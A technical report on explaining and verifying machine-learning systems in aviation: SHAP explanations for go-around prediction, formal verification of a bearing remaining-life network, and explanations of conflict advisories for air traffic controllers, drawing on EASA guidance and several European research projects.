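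Without an alert, a go-around brought the two aircraft within 1.93 nautical miles of each other while they were less than 300 metres apart in height. The rules require them to be at least 3 miles apart or 300 metres apart in height. A correct alert at 4 miles kept them more than 1,000 metres apart in height whenever they were closer than 3 miles. It also reduced the number of instructions or calls the controller had to make once both were airborne from three to one.

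At 2 miles, an alert changed nothing because the departing aircraft already had permission to take off. At 6 miles, the controller kept that aircraft off the runway, so a false alert wasted a gap between arrivals. At 4 miles, the departing aircraft was already on the runway when the alert came. The controller did not let it take off and, because it was blocking the runway, ordered the arriving aircraft to go around, even when the alert was false.

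After a false alert at 4 miles, the records would show an alert followed by a go-around, so the output monitoring in EASA's objective EXP-06 could count the alert as correct. If engineers later retrained the model on those records, they would be training it on a wrong label. The records therefore need to show whether the pilots or the controller started the go-around.

In CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, project coordinator Lukas Beller said that predictive systems must increase capacity cost-efficiently or improve safety and resilience, and ideally do both. The alerts at 4 miles improved safety in the simulation, but each false alert meant a lost landing. At Munich's rate of 27 correct alerts to 4 false ones, the alerts are worthwhile if the harm from a false alert is less than about seven times the benefit of a correct one. The simulation study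 does not establish what ratio would be acceptable.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The team used SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, to explain the predictions. It is based on Lloyd Shapley's work from the early 1950s on how players should divide what they earn together. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the prediction for one flight and the average prediction.

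Let N be the set of all n features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in S have this flight's values and the others vary as they do in a reference group of flights. The contribution of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins S. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The contribution is thus the average change over all the orders in which someone could add the features.

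Suppose a model has only two features, speed and height, and gives these risks of a go-around for one flight:

| Features with this flight's values | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 |
| Speed | 0.08 |
| Height | 0.05 |
| Speed and height | 0.20 |

Speed raises the risk by 0.06 if it is added first and by 0.15 if it is added after height, which averages 0.105. Height raises the risk by 0.03 if it is added first and by 0.12 if it is added second, which averages 0.075. The two averages add up to 0.18, the full rise from 0.02 to 0.20.

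Speed alone would add 0.06 and height alone 0.03. The other 0.09 of the rise appears only when the aircraft is both fast and high, and the formula divides it equally between speed and height. Someone who saw only the two contributions would not know that half of the rise depends on the combination.

Software for models like LightGBM often calculates contributions in log-odds rather than probabilities, so a contribution's effect on the predicted risk depends on the starting risk. A contribution of 1 raises a 0.3% risk to 0.8% and a 50% risk to 73%.

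### What the plots showed

SafeOPS produced two kinds of plot. The global ranking orders features by the average size of their contributions over all approaches, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the risk. The summary plot has a row for each feature, with a dot in each row for every flight. The dot's position shows the feature's contribution, and its colour shows the feature's value.

Near the runway, vertical speed and energy (a combination of speed and height) ranked high at both airports. Farther out, the weather, recent traffic and flight details mattered more. Hernández and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the predictions were weaker there, since most aircraft that later go around still fly much like the others at that distance.

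In Munich's 4-mile model, the callsign and the runway were the main features. The researchers suggest that the callsign may matter because some crews know the airport better than others. The model may also have memorised callsigns that happened to belong to go-arounds in the training data. The week of the year, which ranked first in the earlier Munich model, raises a similar concern, because the data cover less than two years and so include each week at most twice. The ranking was useful here because it revealed possible memorisation, which engineers could check for by testing the model on whole weeks left out of training.

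The team also trained a neural network that processes each approach as a sequence. At 2 miles from Munich, it had the same recall as the LightGBM model, but its five most important features included temperature and the hour of the day. Temperature was not in the top 20 for any LightGBM model. The two rankings are not strictly comparable because they come from different versions of SHAP and cover different parts of the approach, but they suggest that two models can perform equally well while relying on different information.

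### Where the ranking and the alert disagree

In a hypothetical model, a tailwind feature adds 0.30 to the predicted risk in 1% of approaches and nothing in the rest. The average size of its contribution is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. A speed feature that moves every prediction up or down by 0.02 has an average of 0.02, so it ranks far higher. But on a flight with a strong tailwind, the tailwind contributes 15 times as much as speed. A controller who used the overall ranking to explain an alert on that flight would wrongly attribute it to speed.

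The SafeOPS models show a similar difference. At 8 miles from Frankfurt, wind speed was the most important factor overall, but high vertical speed was very important for some flights that the model classed as go-arounds.

Rare alerts make the problem worse. The Munich model gave an alert on about 0.07% of approaches at 4 miles, so almost all the flights behind the ranking had no alert. A feature that added 0.50 to the risk in every alert and nothing elsewhere would score only about 0.0003. Engineers can reduce the problem by making a second ranking from the alerts alone, but that would still average over alerts with different causes.

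SafeOPS also used the ranking to reduce the model's inputs. It kept removing the features with the smallest average contributions and retraining until performance became significantly worse. At 2 miles from Munich, this reduced 152 features to 22. The smaller model gave 42 correct alerts and 9 false ones, compared with 44 and 6 for the full model. The procedure could remove a feature that is decisive only in rare cases if losing it hardly affected the overall score.

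The published plots explain the smaller models, not the full models whose precision the simulation study reports.

### Later work

More recent research has used similar methods. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), a study of New York's JFK airport, set out to analyse the contributing features both across all flights and for individual flights. In a master's thesis on Barcelona and Madrid, Zuazo Angulo uses SHAP and reports an accuracy of over 80% up to two minutes before a go-around. Accuracy is hard to interpret for rare events. If three approaches in a thousand end in a go-around, a program that never gives an alert is 99.7% accurate.

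*A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) examines a related question, whether aircraft descend steadily or level off on the way down. Using data from 1,094 flights into Doha, the researchers selected the features that SHAP ranked highest and turned them into rules with terms such as "high" and "low". People can apply these rules to a single flight, but the rules cannot include a feature that the ranking excluded.

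Rodrigues and Creen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*, ranked the causes of predicted incidents in artificial data. Controller workload and bad weather were among the most important, which they consider consistent with established theory. But researchers who create data also choose the relationships in them, so this agreement is weak evidence about real control rooms. Artificial data would be more useful for testing the explanations, because engineers could add a rare cause, like the tailwind, and check whether the explanations include it.

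### Features that move together

The energy feature is the aircraft's height multiplied by gravity, plus half the square of its speed, so it can be calculated from height and speed. When SHAP combines this flight's speed and height with the energy of another flight, the resulting input describes an aircraft that cannot exist, and the model's output for it may mean little.

Engineers can instead take the missing values only from flights that match the known ones. This avoids impossible combinations of values but can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only speed, high speed raises the predicted risk from 0.02 to 0.08, and speed and energy are always high together. Knowing that either one is high then gives a risk of 0.08, so the formula assigns 0.03 to each. The original method would assign 0.06 to speed and nothing to energy. The original method is therefore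 better for finding out what the model uses, as long as engineers check the important results with realistic flights.

Related features can also each rank low even when their combined contribution is large. The 4-mile model receives the vertical speed at 13 points along the approach. If these 13 values contribute 0.13 in total, each may contribute only 0.01 and rank below a callsign that contributes 0.02. Adding up the contributions of related features before ranking solves this. Hernández and colleagues similarly advise against relying on individual features or their exact rank.

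### The choice of comparison

A feature's contribution to a prediction depends on the reference group. Suppose the predicted risk for one arrival on a windy afternoon is 0.20, while the average is 0.12 for the other arrivals that afternoon and 0.02 for the whole year. An explanation that uses the whole year as its reference has to account for a rise of 0.18, much of which may come from the wind. The rise is only 0.08 relative to the other arrivals that afternoon, and the wind contributes almost nothing to it because it affects them all.

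Both explanations are correct, but a controller already knows about the wind and probably wants to know what is different about this aircraft. An engineer studying the model over a year needs the yearly average. The requirement should therefore specify which reference group the explanation uses.

The choice of comparison flight also affects the tailwind example. The score of 0.003 comes from comparing each flight with one that has no tailwind. The average flight includes a small share of the tailwind effect, so comparing against it instead gives each of the 99% of approaches without a tailwind a contribution of −0.003. This roughly doubles the score to 0.006, but speed still ranks first.

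### Contribution and cause

Hernández and colleagues warn that SHAP results do not establish what causes go-arounds. For example, go-arounds in the previous hour may raise the predicted risk without causing the next go-around, because the same gusty wind affects several aircraft.

A controller cannot tell from a feature's contribution how changing that feature would affect even the model's prediction. In the example with two features, speed contributes 0.105, but if speed returned to its usual range while height stayed the same, the predicted risk would fall by 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.05. The two numbers differ because SHAP divides a prediction among features rather than predicting the effect of a change. An engineer can measure that effect on the model by running it again with a different speed. Finding out whether slowing the real aircraft would prevent the go-around requires evidence from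 flight data, simulators and pilots.

### Which requirement each plot could satisfy

A SafeOPS requirement asks the system to provide information on the contributing factors "responsible for the prediction". The project marked it as achieved and cited its rankings and summary plots as evidence. These plots describe the model over many flights, but a controller with an alert on the screen would take the requirement to mean that particular alert. Each plot suits a different requirement:

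| Plot | Global or local? | Requirement it could satisfy | Additional evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | Global | Developers look for suspicious features, such as callsigns | Tests on weeks left out of training, and a separate ranking of alerts |
| Summary plot | Global, with individual exceptions visible | Certification engineers check whether high vertical speed raises the risk, and find unusual flights | Reruns of those flights with changed inputs |
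| Contributions for one flight | Local | Investigators find out why one alert appeared | The recorded inputs, model version and reference group |

The summary plot does not explain individual alerts, although Hernández and colleagues call it a "local explanation summary". Each flight has a dot in every row, but nothing connects that flight's dots, so a reader cannot put together all the contributions for one flight.

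For single alerts, the project could require the system to list the five features that raised the risk most, compared with other arrivals in the same hour. To test an explanation, engineers would replace those five with typical values, update any features calculated from them, and run the model again. The explanation would pass if the predicted risk fell below the alert threshold. If all 68 alerts from the Frankfurt test at 4 miles passed, the project could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such explanations would fail. If all 31 alerts from Munich passed, it could claim with the same confidence only that fewer than about 9% would fail.

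## Remaining-life estimation: formal proof in place of explanation

Even if all 68 alerts passed, they would be only a sample of the go-around model's behavior. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated region, so it can rule out faults that a sample might miss. EASA and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried it on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They published their report on the project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), in April 2023.

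### The bearing estimator

A part's remaining useful life is how long it can keep working before it fails or needs replacing. According to EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the bearings are part of airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. The airline may throw away a sound bearing if an estimate is too low, or keep a worn one in service if it is too high.

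In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe the estimator as a convolutional neural network, a filter-based type also used for images. Its input is a set of condition indicators, measurements that reflect wear, recorded over a window of time.

In the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties the project checked. Robustness here covers only inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, which is narrower than EASA's definition. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the right direction as wear increases.

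EASA and Collins Aerospace report that the demonstrations provided concrete evidence that formal methods, with some supporting statistics, can help check these properties and the quality of the data. They do not recommend a particular tool, and they conclude that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

### Requirements as formulas

A verification tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. If it succeeds, it returns either a proof that the property holds for every input in the region or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the property. It may also run out of time and return neither.

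Let x be the readings for one bearing and f(x) its estimated life. A stability requirement could then be

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ|xᵢ| for every input i

With δ = 5% and ε = 20 hours, no combination of 5% errors in the readings may change the estimate by more than 20 hours. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, instead sets a lower and an upper limit for each data point:

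l(x) ≤ f(x′) ≤ u(x)

This form would suit bearings better, because overestimates are more dangerous. The applicant could allow the estimate to fall by 40 hours but rise by only 10.

For monotonicity, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, consider an indicator's whole sequence of values in the time window. If w is such a sequence, with higher values meaning more wear, and z stands for all the other inputs, one possible formula is

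f(w′, z) ≤ f(w, z) for all w′ with wₜ ≤ w′ₜ ≤ 1.2wₜ at every time t

The estimated life must not increase when the readings rise by up to 20%. Collins has also contributed its bearing networks to an annual competition for verification tools. The organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), gives shifts of 5% to 20% for the monotonicity tests.

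The formula is weaker than full monotonicity because it compares the raised readings only with the original ones. An estimate of 240 hours could fall to 150 when the readings rise by 10%, then climb back to 200 when they rise by 20%, and the network would still pass. Checking full monotonicity means comparing every pair of inputs, so the property has to refer to the same network twice. The competition's standard format could not express such a property until a new version appeared in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

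### A proof for one neuron

The simplest kind of proof replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Take an invented estimator with a single ReLU neuron, which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Its inputs are vibration v and temperature t, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

a = max(0, 2v + t − 1)

f = 300 − 100a hours

For a bearing with v = 0.6 and t = 0.4, the sum is 0.6 and the estimate is 240 hours. Suppose each reading may be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, and the estimate must not change by more than 20 hours.

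1. Vibration lies between 0.55 and 0.65, so 2v lies between 1.10 and 1.30.
2. Temperature lies between 0.35 and 0.45, so the sum lies between 0.45 and 0.75.
3. The whole range is positive, so the neuron passes it on unchanged.
4. The estimate therefore lies between 225 and 255 hours.

The estimate never changes by more than 15 hours, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the limit were 10 hours, the property would be false. The input v = 0.65, t = 0.45 would be a counterexample, because the estimate there is 225 hours.

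In larger networks, the calculated ranges often become much wider than the real ones. Suppose two neurons, a₁ and a₂, both output v, and the estimate is 300 + 100a₁ − 100a₂. Vibration cancels out, so the estimate is always 300 hours. But interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range of 290 to 310. If the limit were 5 hours, the tool could neither prove the property nor find a counterexample.

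The tool could then split the region at v = 0.60 and repeat the calculation for each half. Both halves give a range of 295 to 305, which is narrow enough. When a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative, tools may also have to handle the two cases separately. With 30 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the example, vibration would then cancel out, and the tool would not need to split.

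### One data point or the whole domain

The proof for the single neuron covers one bearing's readings and readings close to them. Engineers use "verified" both for this kind of result and for a property that holds over the whole operational design domain, but only the second describes the whole model.

Kirov and colleagues started with global requirements and reduced them to local properties at the points in the test data set. They then combined two methods. Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges, as in the example, and can prove a property. Simulation-based falsification searches for inputs that violate it. If neither method succeeds for a given point, the result there remains open. The researchers report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable, but they leave the error that the reduction introduces to future work.

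That error could be large. Suppose an estimator has ten inputs, and each proof lets every input vary by 5% of its full range in either direction. One proof then covers a tenth of each range, or one ten-billionth of the domain's volume. Ten thousand proofs would cover at most a millionth. The uncovered part may matter less than this suggests, because some combinations of readings never occur, but an applicant would have to show that.

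The local proofs can still support a statistical claim. If a team proved stability at 300 points drawn independently from real operations, it could claim with 95% confidence that the network is stable around at least 99% of future inputs. The team would have to count every timeout as a failure, because the points a tool cannot settle may be those where the output changes sharply.

A requirement can also define the region without referring to a data point. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of an ACAS Xu network in a study that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes as foundational. One property states that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. The documentation of DNNV, a toolkit for checking such properties, reproduces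 this one.

| Property | Inputs covered by the proof | Local or global? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The estimate is stable at one test point | A small region around the point | Local |
| The estimate is stable at every test point | Many small regions | Local; a claim about the remaining inputs needs statistics |
| No "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and approaching | Every input that meets the condition | Global, if the region includes all such inputs in the domain |
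| More wear never increases the estimated life | Every relevant pair of inputs in the domain | Global |

The ACAS Xu property can be global even though its region is only part of the domain, because the requirement doesn't apply elsewhere. The applicant has to define "ahead" and "approaching" broadly enough to include every dangerous case.

### The cost of covering the whole domain

*Bounding the Black Box* notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and concludes that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That conclusion is too strong, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and sets no limit at any particular size. The tools in the 2026 competition attempted benchmarks based on much larger networks, including VGG16, an image network with about 138 million parameters.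 They did not necessarily solve these benchmarks, though, and the properties checked for image networks usually cover only a small region around one picture.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives a more convincing account of where the limit lies. It reports that the computation Reluplex, an early verification tool, needs grows exponentially with network size, which in practice restricts the tool to bounded local regions. It adds that formal methods have not yet been used to show that a network follows an intended policy across a complete grid of inputs. Naseer's *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees* (2025) similarly finds that poor scalability often limits formal work to yes-or-no answers about a few kinds of behaviour.

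A rough calculation shows why the number of inputs matters so much. The 2026 competition allowed at most six hours for each benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues illustrate with 100 properties at 3.6 minutes each. Suppose engineers divided every input into ten intervals and each resulting box took 3.6 minutes:

- With five inputs, there would be 100,000 boxes. One computer would need 250 days, and 250 computers would need one day.
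- With ten inputs, the ten billion boxes of the climb-rate example would take one computer about 68,000 years.

A good tool would use larger boxes wherever the output changes little, so it could need much less computation. But the computation would still rise steeply with the number of inputs, and a network that processes a window of sensor readings can easily have hundreds of inputs.

Cofer therefore suggests starting with networks that have only a few sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He thinks even assurance level A is possible for these, whereas EASA currently stops at level C. He does not expect complex networks to meet the necessary objectives yet. For some simple systems, he also suggests rounding the inputs to values in the training data. The network would then have a finite list of possible inputs, and if the list were short enough, engineers could test them all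 without a proof.

### From the proof to the installed network

A proof also depends on how the computer does arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods implicitly assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Two programs can therefore calculate slightly different outputs for the same network and input, and in a case close to the limit, one output can fall within it and the other outside.

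The organisers tightened their rules for counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if its input satisfies the specification exactly and a fixed reference program confirms that the output breaks the property. If the output is within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

An applicant can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. In the example with one neuron, the estimate changes by at most 15 hours, and the limit is 20. Suppose the applicant can show that conversion to the target computer alters any estimate by at most one hour. The difference between two estimates then grows by at most two hours, to at most 17, so the installed network still meets the requirement.

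The tool itself may also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a false proof may go undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample, because even the competition organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. They deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. An applicant would need similar caution, for example by running a second tool that works in a different way.

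### What a proof can explain

Of the aims EASA lists under EXP-02, proof is best suited to showing the absence of unintended behaviour. A certification engineer may want to know whether more vibration can ever increase the estimated life of a bearing. A proof of monotonicity over the whole domain would settle this, whereas sensible-looking explanations would give only some evidence that it can't.

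Engineers still have to choose the right properties to check. Cofer describes how the verification tool Marabou was used to analyse a Boeing network for avoiding other aircraft. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as expected. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A valid proof of the first property alone would not have revealed that the network was unsafe.

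A system that performs well on average can also be unsafe in unlikely conditions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. The researchers discovered its vulnerability to unlikely wind disturbances only through verification.

Stability and monotonicity are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. A program that always answered "240 hours" would be stable over the whole domain, and its estimate would never rise with vibration, but it would be useless. The applicant therefore still needs accuracy tests on unseen bearings.

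A stability proof also would not explain to a mechanic why a particular bearing is estimated to have 240 hours left. As with a generalisation bound, the same proof could hold for two networks that rely on different readings, so the proof alone would not satisfy a requirement to explain that estimate. It could satisfy a requirement to exclude a specified behaviour, and it would be clearer to classify it as learning assurance.

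A proof can, however, make a local explanation more reliable. Suppose the airline orders a new bearing when the estimate falls below 200 hours. For the single-neuron estimator, that happens when 2v + t exceeds 2. At the present temperature of 0.4, vibration would have to rise from 0.6 to more than 0.8. This explanation shows the mechanic what would change the decision, and a verification tool can prove that no smaller rise in vibration would do so. Naseer has done similar work on how sensitive a network is to noise in each input.

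Designers can also choose a model that is easier to read and verify. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) presents an engine-life model with 13 numerical inputs and 333 grouped rules. Its structure makes the estimate monotonic under stated conditions, and the rules are simple enough for a verification tool to represent exactly. The researchers did not run such a tool, so they do not claim to have proved any of the model's four intended properties. One property specifies what the model must do when its damage estimate reaches a set limit. Proving this property would not help if the engine failed in a way that the damage estimate does not capture.

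## Conflict advisories for air traffic controllers: explanations during operations

A conflict advisory is a suggestion for keeping two aircraft apart, such as turning one of them or changing its altitude. Controllers of cruising traffic usually keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may have less than a minute to judge an advisory, whereas engineers can spend months on a proof before the system that produces it enters service.

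### An advisory with two minutes left

In an invented example, Alfa and Bravo are cruising at 35,000 feet and 480 knots. Alfa is flying east, and Bravo is flying south and will cross Alfa's path from the left. Alfa is 20.8 miles from the crossing point and Bravo is 17.4. In two minutes each flies 16 miles, which leaves Alfa 4.8 miles from the crossing point and Bravo 1.4. They are then √(4.8² + 1.4²) = 5 miles apart and still closing.

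The system advises the controller to turn Alfa 20 degrees left, so that it passes behind Bravo. If the turn itself took no time, the alternatives would compare as follows:

| Action | Closest distance |
| --- | --- |
| No turn | 2.4 miles |
| Alfa turns 20° right now | 2.3 miles |
| Alfa turns 10° left now | 4.7 miles |
| Alfa turns 15° left now | 5.9 miles |
| Alfa turns 20° left now | 7.1 miles |
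| Alfa turns 20° left after 40 seconds | 5.7 miles |
| Alfa turns 20° left after 75 seconds | 4.6 miles |

The advised turn keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart only if Alfa starts it within about 63 seconds. The radio call, the crew's reply and the turn itself use part of that time, so the controller may have only half a minute to decide.

### What EASA asks of an explanation for users

From Level 1B upwards, where a system helps a person decide, EASA expects users to need explanations. Under objective EXP-10, the applicant describes this need for each output that matters to the user's tasks. EASA then proposes five attributes that make explainability possible to assess:

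| Attribute | What the applicant has to do | For the advised turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understandability (EXP-11) | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Nobody should be able to mistake "left 20°" for a heading of 020° |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | Enable the user to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate | Give the closest distance with and without the turn |
| Level of abstraction (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust; let users adjust it where the system allows | Show one line now and the rejected alternatives later |
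| Timeliness (EXP-15, EXP-16) | Decide when explanations appear, and provide more detail on request | Show the distances with the advisory and keep them up to date |
| Validity (EXP-17) | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Make sure that 7.1 miles is correct |

EASA suggests means of compliance for EXP-11 to EXP-16 but gives none for EXP-17 and does not define validity. A valid explanation could be one that is true of the traffic or one that is true of the model. In ISO/IEC's terms, "the turn leaves 7.1 miles" is a justification. This suits the controller, who has to judge the turn rather than the model. An investigator also needs the rationale. The applicant should therefore state which meaning of validity applies to each explanation and test the explanation against that meaning.

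The guidance on timing is also unclear. EASA recommends concise explanations in time-critical situations, but also writes that a user in such a situation would neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation. In the example, the controller benefits from seeing the two distances because they are quick to check against the radar picture. The controller can learn later why the system preferred a turn to a descent.

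### What controllers should learn before the shift

A controller deciding about Alfa mainly needs a local explanation, because an overall ranking of inputs would not show whether this turn clears Bravo. But EASA's list of what a relevant explanation might contain goes well beyond one output, and an explanation that covered all of it would take more than half a minute to read. The list includes the system's goal, the traffic it considered, its data sources, any trade-offs, its usual way of reasoning and the assumptions behind its training.

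EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for knowledge that users gain in training and later use to interpret the system's behaviour. The European research project ARTIMATION illustrates why this global knowledge matters. According to *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, its algorithm scored possible solutions by the duration of conflicts, the length of the flight paths and the number of turns. Experienced controllers pointed out that they sometimes move several aircraft a little so that no single flight is disrupted too much. The algorithm did not consider this and tended to move fewer aircraft. A controller who had learned this in training would understand many of its odd-looking suggestions without a separate explanation for each.

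Training also has to cover warnings. EXP-18 requires procedures for users to follow when the system detects unfamiliar inputs or low confidence, and EXP-19 requires the system to warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act.

### Experiments with controllers

MAHALO, another European project, tested whether more detail makes controllers more willing to follow advisories. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand and, four to six weeks later, responded to 18 advisories. Some advisories matched the controller's own style, some matched the group's, and others came from an optimiser that ignored both.

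The researchers also used three versions of the display. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third also included text giving the reason for the advice and the intended distance between the aircraft.

The style of the advisories affected how much controllers agreed with them, but not always in the same direction. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimiser's advisories to those in their own style. The display's level of detail had no significant overall effect on any measure, but its effect seemed to depend on whether the controller liked the solution. In another Italian scenario, with the most detailed display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimiser's target typically left that distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6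 miles.

Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for understanding rather than acceptance, because a good explanation should make people less willing to accept a poor solution. Their samples were small, however. With 18 controllers, a comparison of two displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

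ARTIMATION compared three displays in a test with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds. The "black box" display showed only the solution. The heat map also showed the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored. The storyboard presented the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest workable option.

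All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six students also wanted to use it in future, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. In Alfa's case, a controller who studied the heat map for 60 seconds would have almost no time left to start the turn.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in a later analysis, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, which compares the black box and the heat map, apparently using the same 21 people. They report that the heat map reduced mental workload, which they estimated from brain signals, and made participants more willing to use the system. Hurter and colleagues found the black box significantly more acceptable, although both papers measure acceptance with the same two questions. Nearly all the average scores in the earlier paper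 are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from nine people rather than 21.

| Outcome | Effect of more detail in MAHALO | Effect of more detail in ARTIMATION |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | No overall effect | Lower with the heat map (p = 0.033) in the first paper, higher (p = 0.048) in the second |
| Trust | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Workload | No overall effect on controllers' ratings | Lower brain-signal measure with the heat map |
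| Decision quality | Not measured; the researchers recorded how far controllers changed the advised distance | Participants' opinions only; no difference between heat map and black box (p = 0.62) |

Acceptance is a poor measure of decision quality because a conflict often has several safe solutions. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* reports that, in an earlier experiment, controllers rejected 25% of advisories that were disguised copies of their own solutions. They may have preferred another safe solution that day.

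These experiments also provide little evidence about how to explain trained models. ARTIMATION's algorithm searched for solutions using a written scoring rule. MAHALO had too little data to train a stable model for each controller, so the researchers built the personal advisories from patterns in the controllers' earlier solutions.

### When controllers want explanations

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would need an explanation. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, and they considered 11 possible goals for an explanation. All eight wanted one to write a report, and seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system or to understand why it treated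 two similar conflicts differently. They needed explanations less when they already agreed with the advisory.

All eight controllers reported this need, but even if they were a random sample, the share of all controllers who have it could be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. Still, the answers fit the experts' preference for the plain display in ARTIMATION. Controllers may want most of the explanation after the aircraft are safely apart.

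During operations, controllers seem to benefit from explanations in terms they already use. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes early results from Project Bluebird, a British project in which controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic. For each aircraft, both programs highlighted the other aircraft that limited its options. One program, Hawk, treated an aircraft as a constraint because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference was only 12 knots, which closes a gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

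The explanation was useful here because it exposed a weakness. In the other program, Falcon, the explanation consisted of complete plans for all the aircraft, which controllers valued but found a lot to interpret. The study is preliminary and gives no figures for how often controllers understood either program correctly.

### Three explanations of the same turn

For the controller, the display could draw the new path and add one line:

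> Alfa left 20°, behind Bravo: 7.1 miles. No turn: 2.4 miles. Start within 60 seconds.

The system can produce this from the current positions, speeds and altitudes. It has to recalculate the distances and the remaining time with every radar update. It should also record each version of the line, because otherwise nobody could later tell what the controller had read.

The supervisor can read a longer account after the shift. Suppose Alfa started the turn 40 seconds after the advisory:

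> Alfa and Bravo would have passed 2.4 miles apart. The system aims for 7 miles, so it advised a turn of 20 degrees instead of 15. It rejected a descent because Charlie was nearby at 34,000 feet. Alfa turned after 40 seconds and passed 5.7 miles from Bravo.

An explanation for the room supervisor requires the radar tracks, the rejected alternatives with their predicted distances, the system's target distance, and the time and content of the controller's instruction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a similar record for an experimental system called Mallard. The record links each conflict to the strategy Mallard selected and the resulting changes to the plan, and controllers or instructors can replay it step by step. EASA counts the room supervisor among the end users, so this explanation still falls under operational explainability.

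An investigator would become involved if the aircraft had come too close. Suppose Alfa turned only after 75 seconds and passed 4.6 miles from Bravo:

A rerun of model version 3.2 reproduced the advisory. The model gave no advisory when Bravo was removed from the inputs, and it advised a descent when Charlie was removed. The display still read "7.1 miles" after 75 seconds, although by then the turn could no longer keep the aircraft 5 miles apart.

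The investigator needs the model's inputs at every update, its version and settings, the contents of the screen, and the voice recordings. EXP-09 provides for most of this. The screen contents matter most in this case because they show that the model's advice was sound when it appeared and that the display failed to update the explanation.

### When an explanation supports wrong advice

Suppose a fourth aircraft, Echo, is flying below Alfa and to its left. The controller has just cleared Echo by radio to climb, but nobody has entered the new altitude into the system. The advised turn would now take Alfa towards Echo. The explanation correctly shows that Alfa will pass 7.1 miles from Bravo, but it may also make the controller more confident and draw attention away from Echo.

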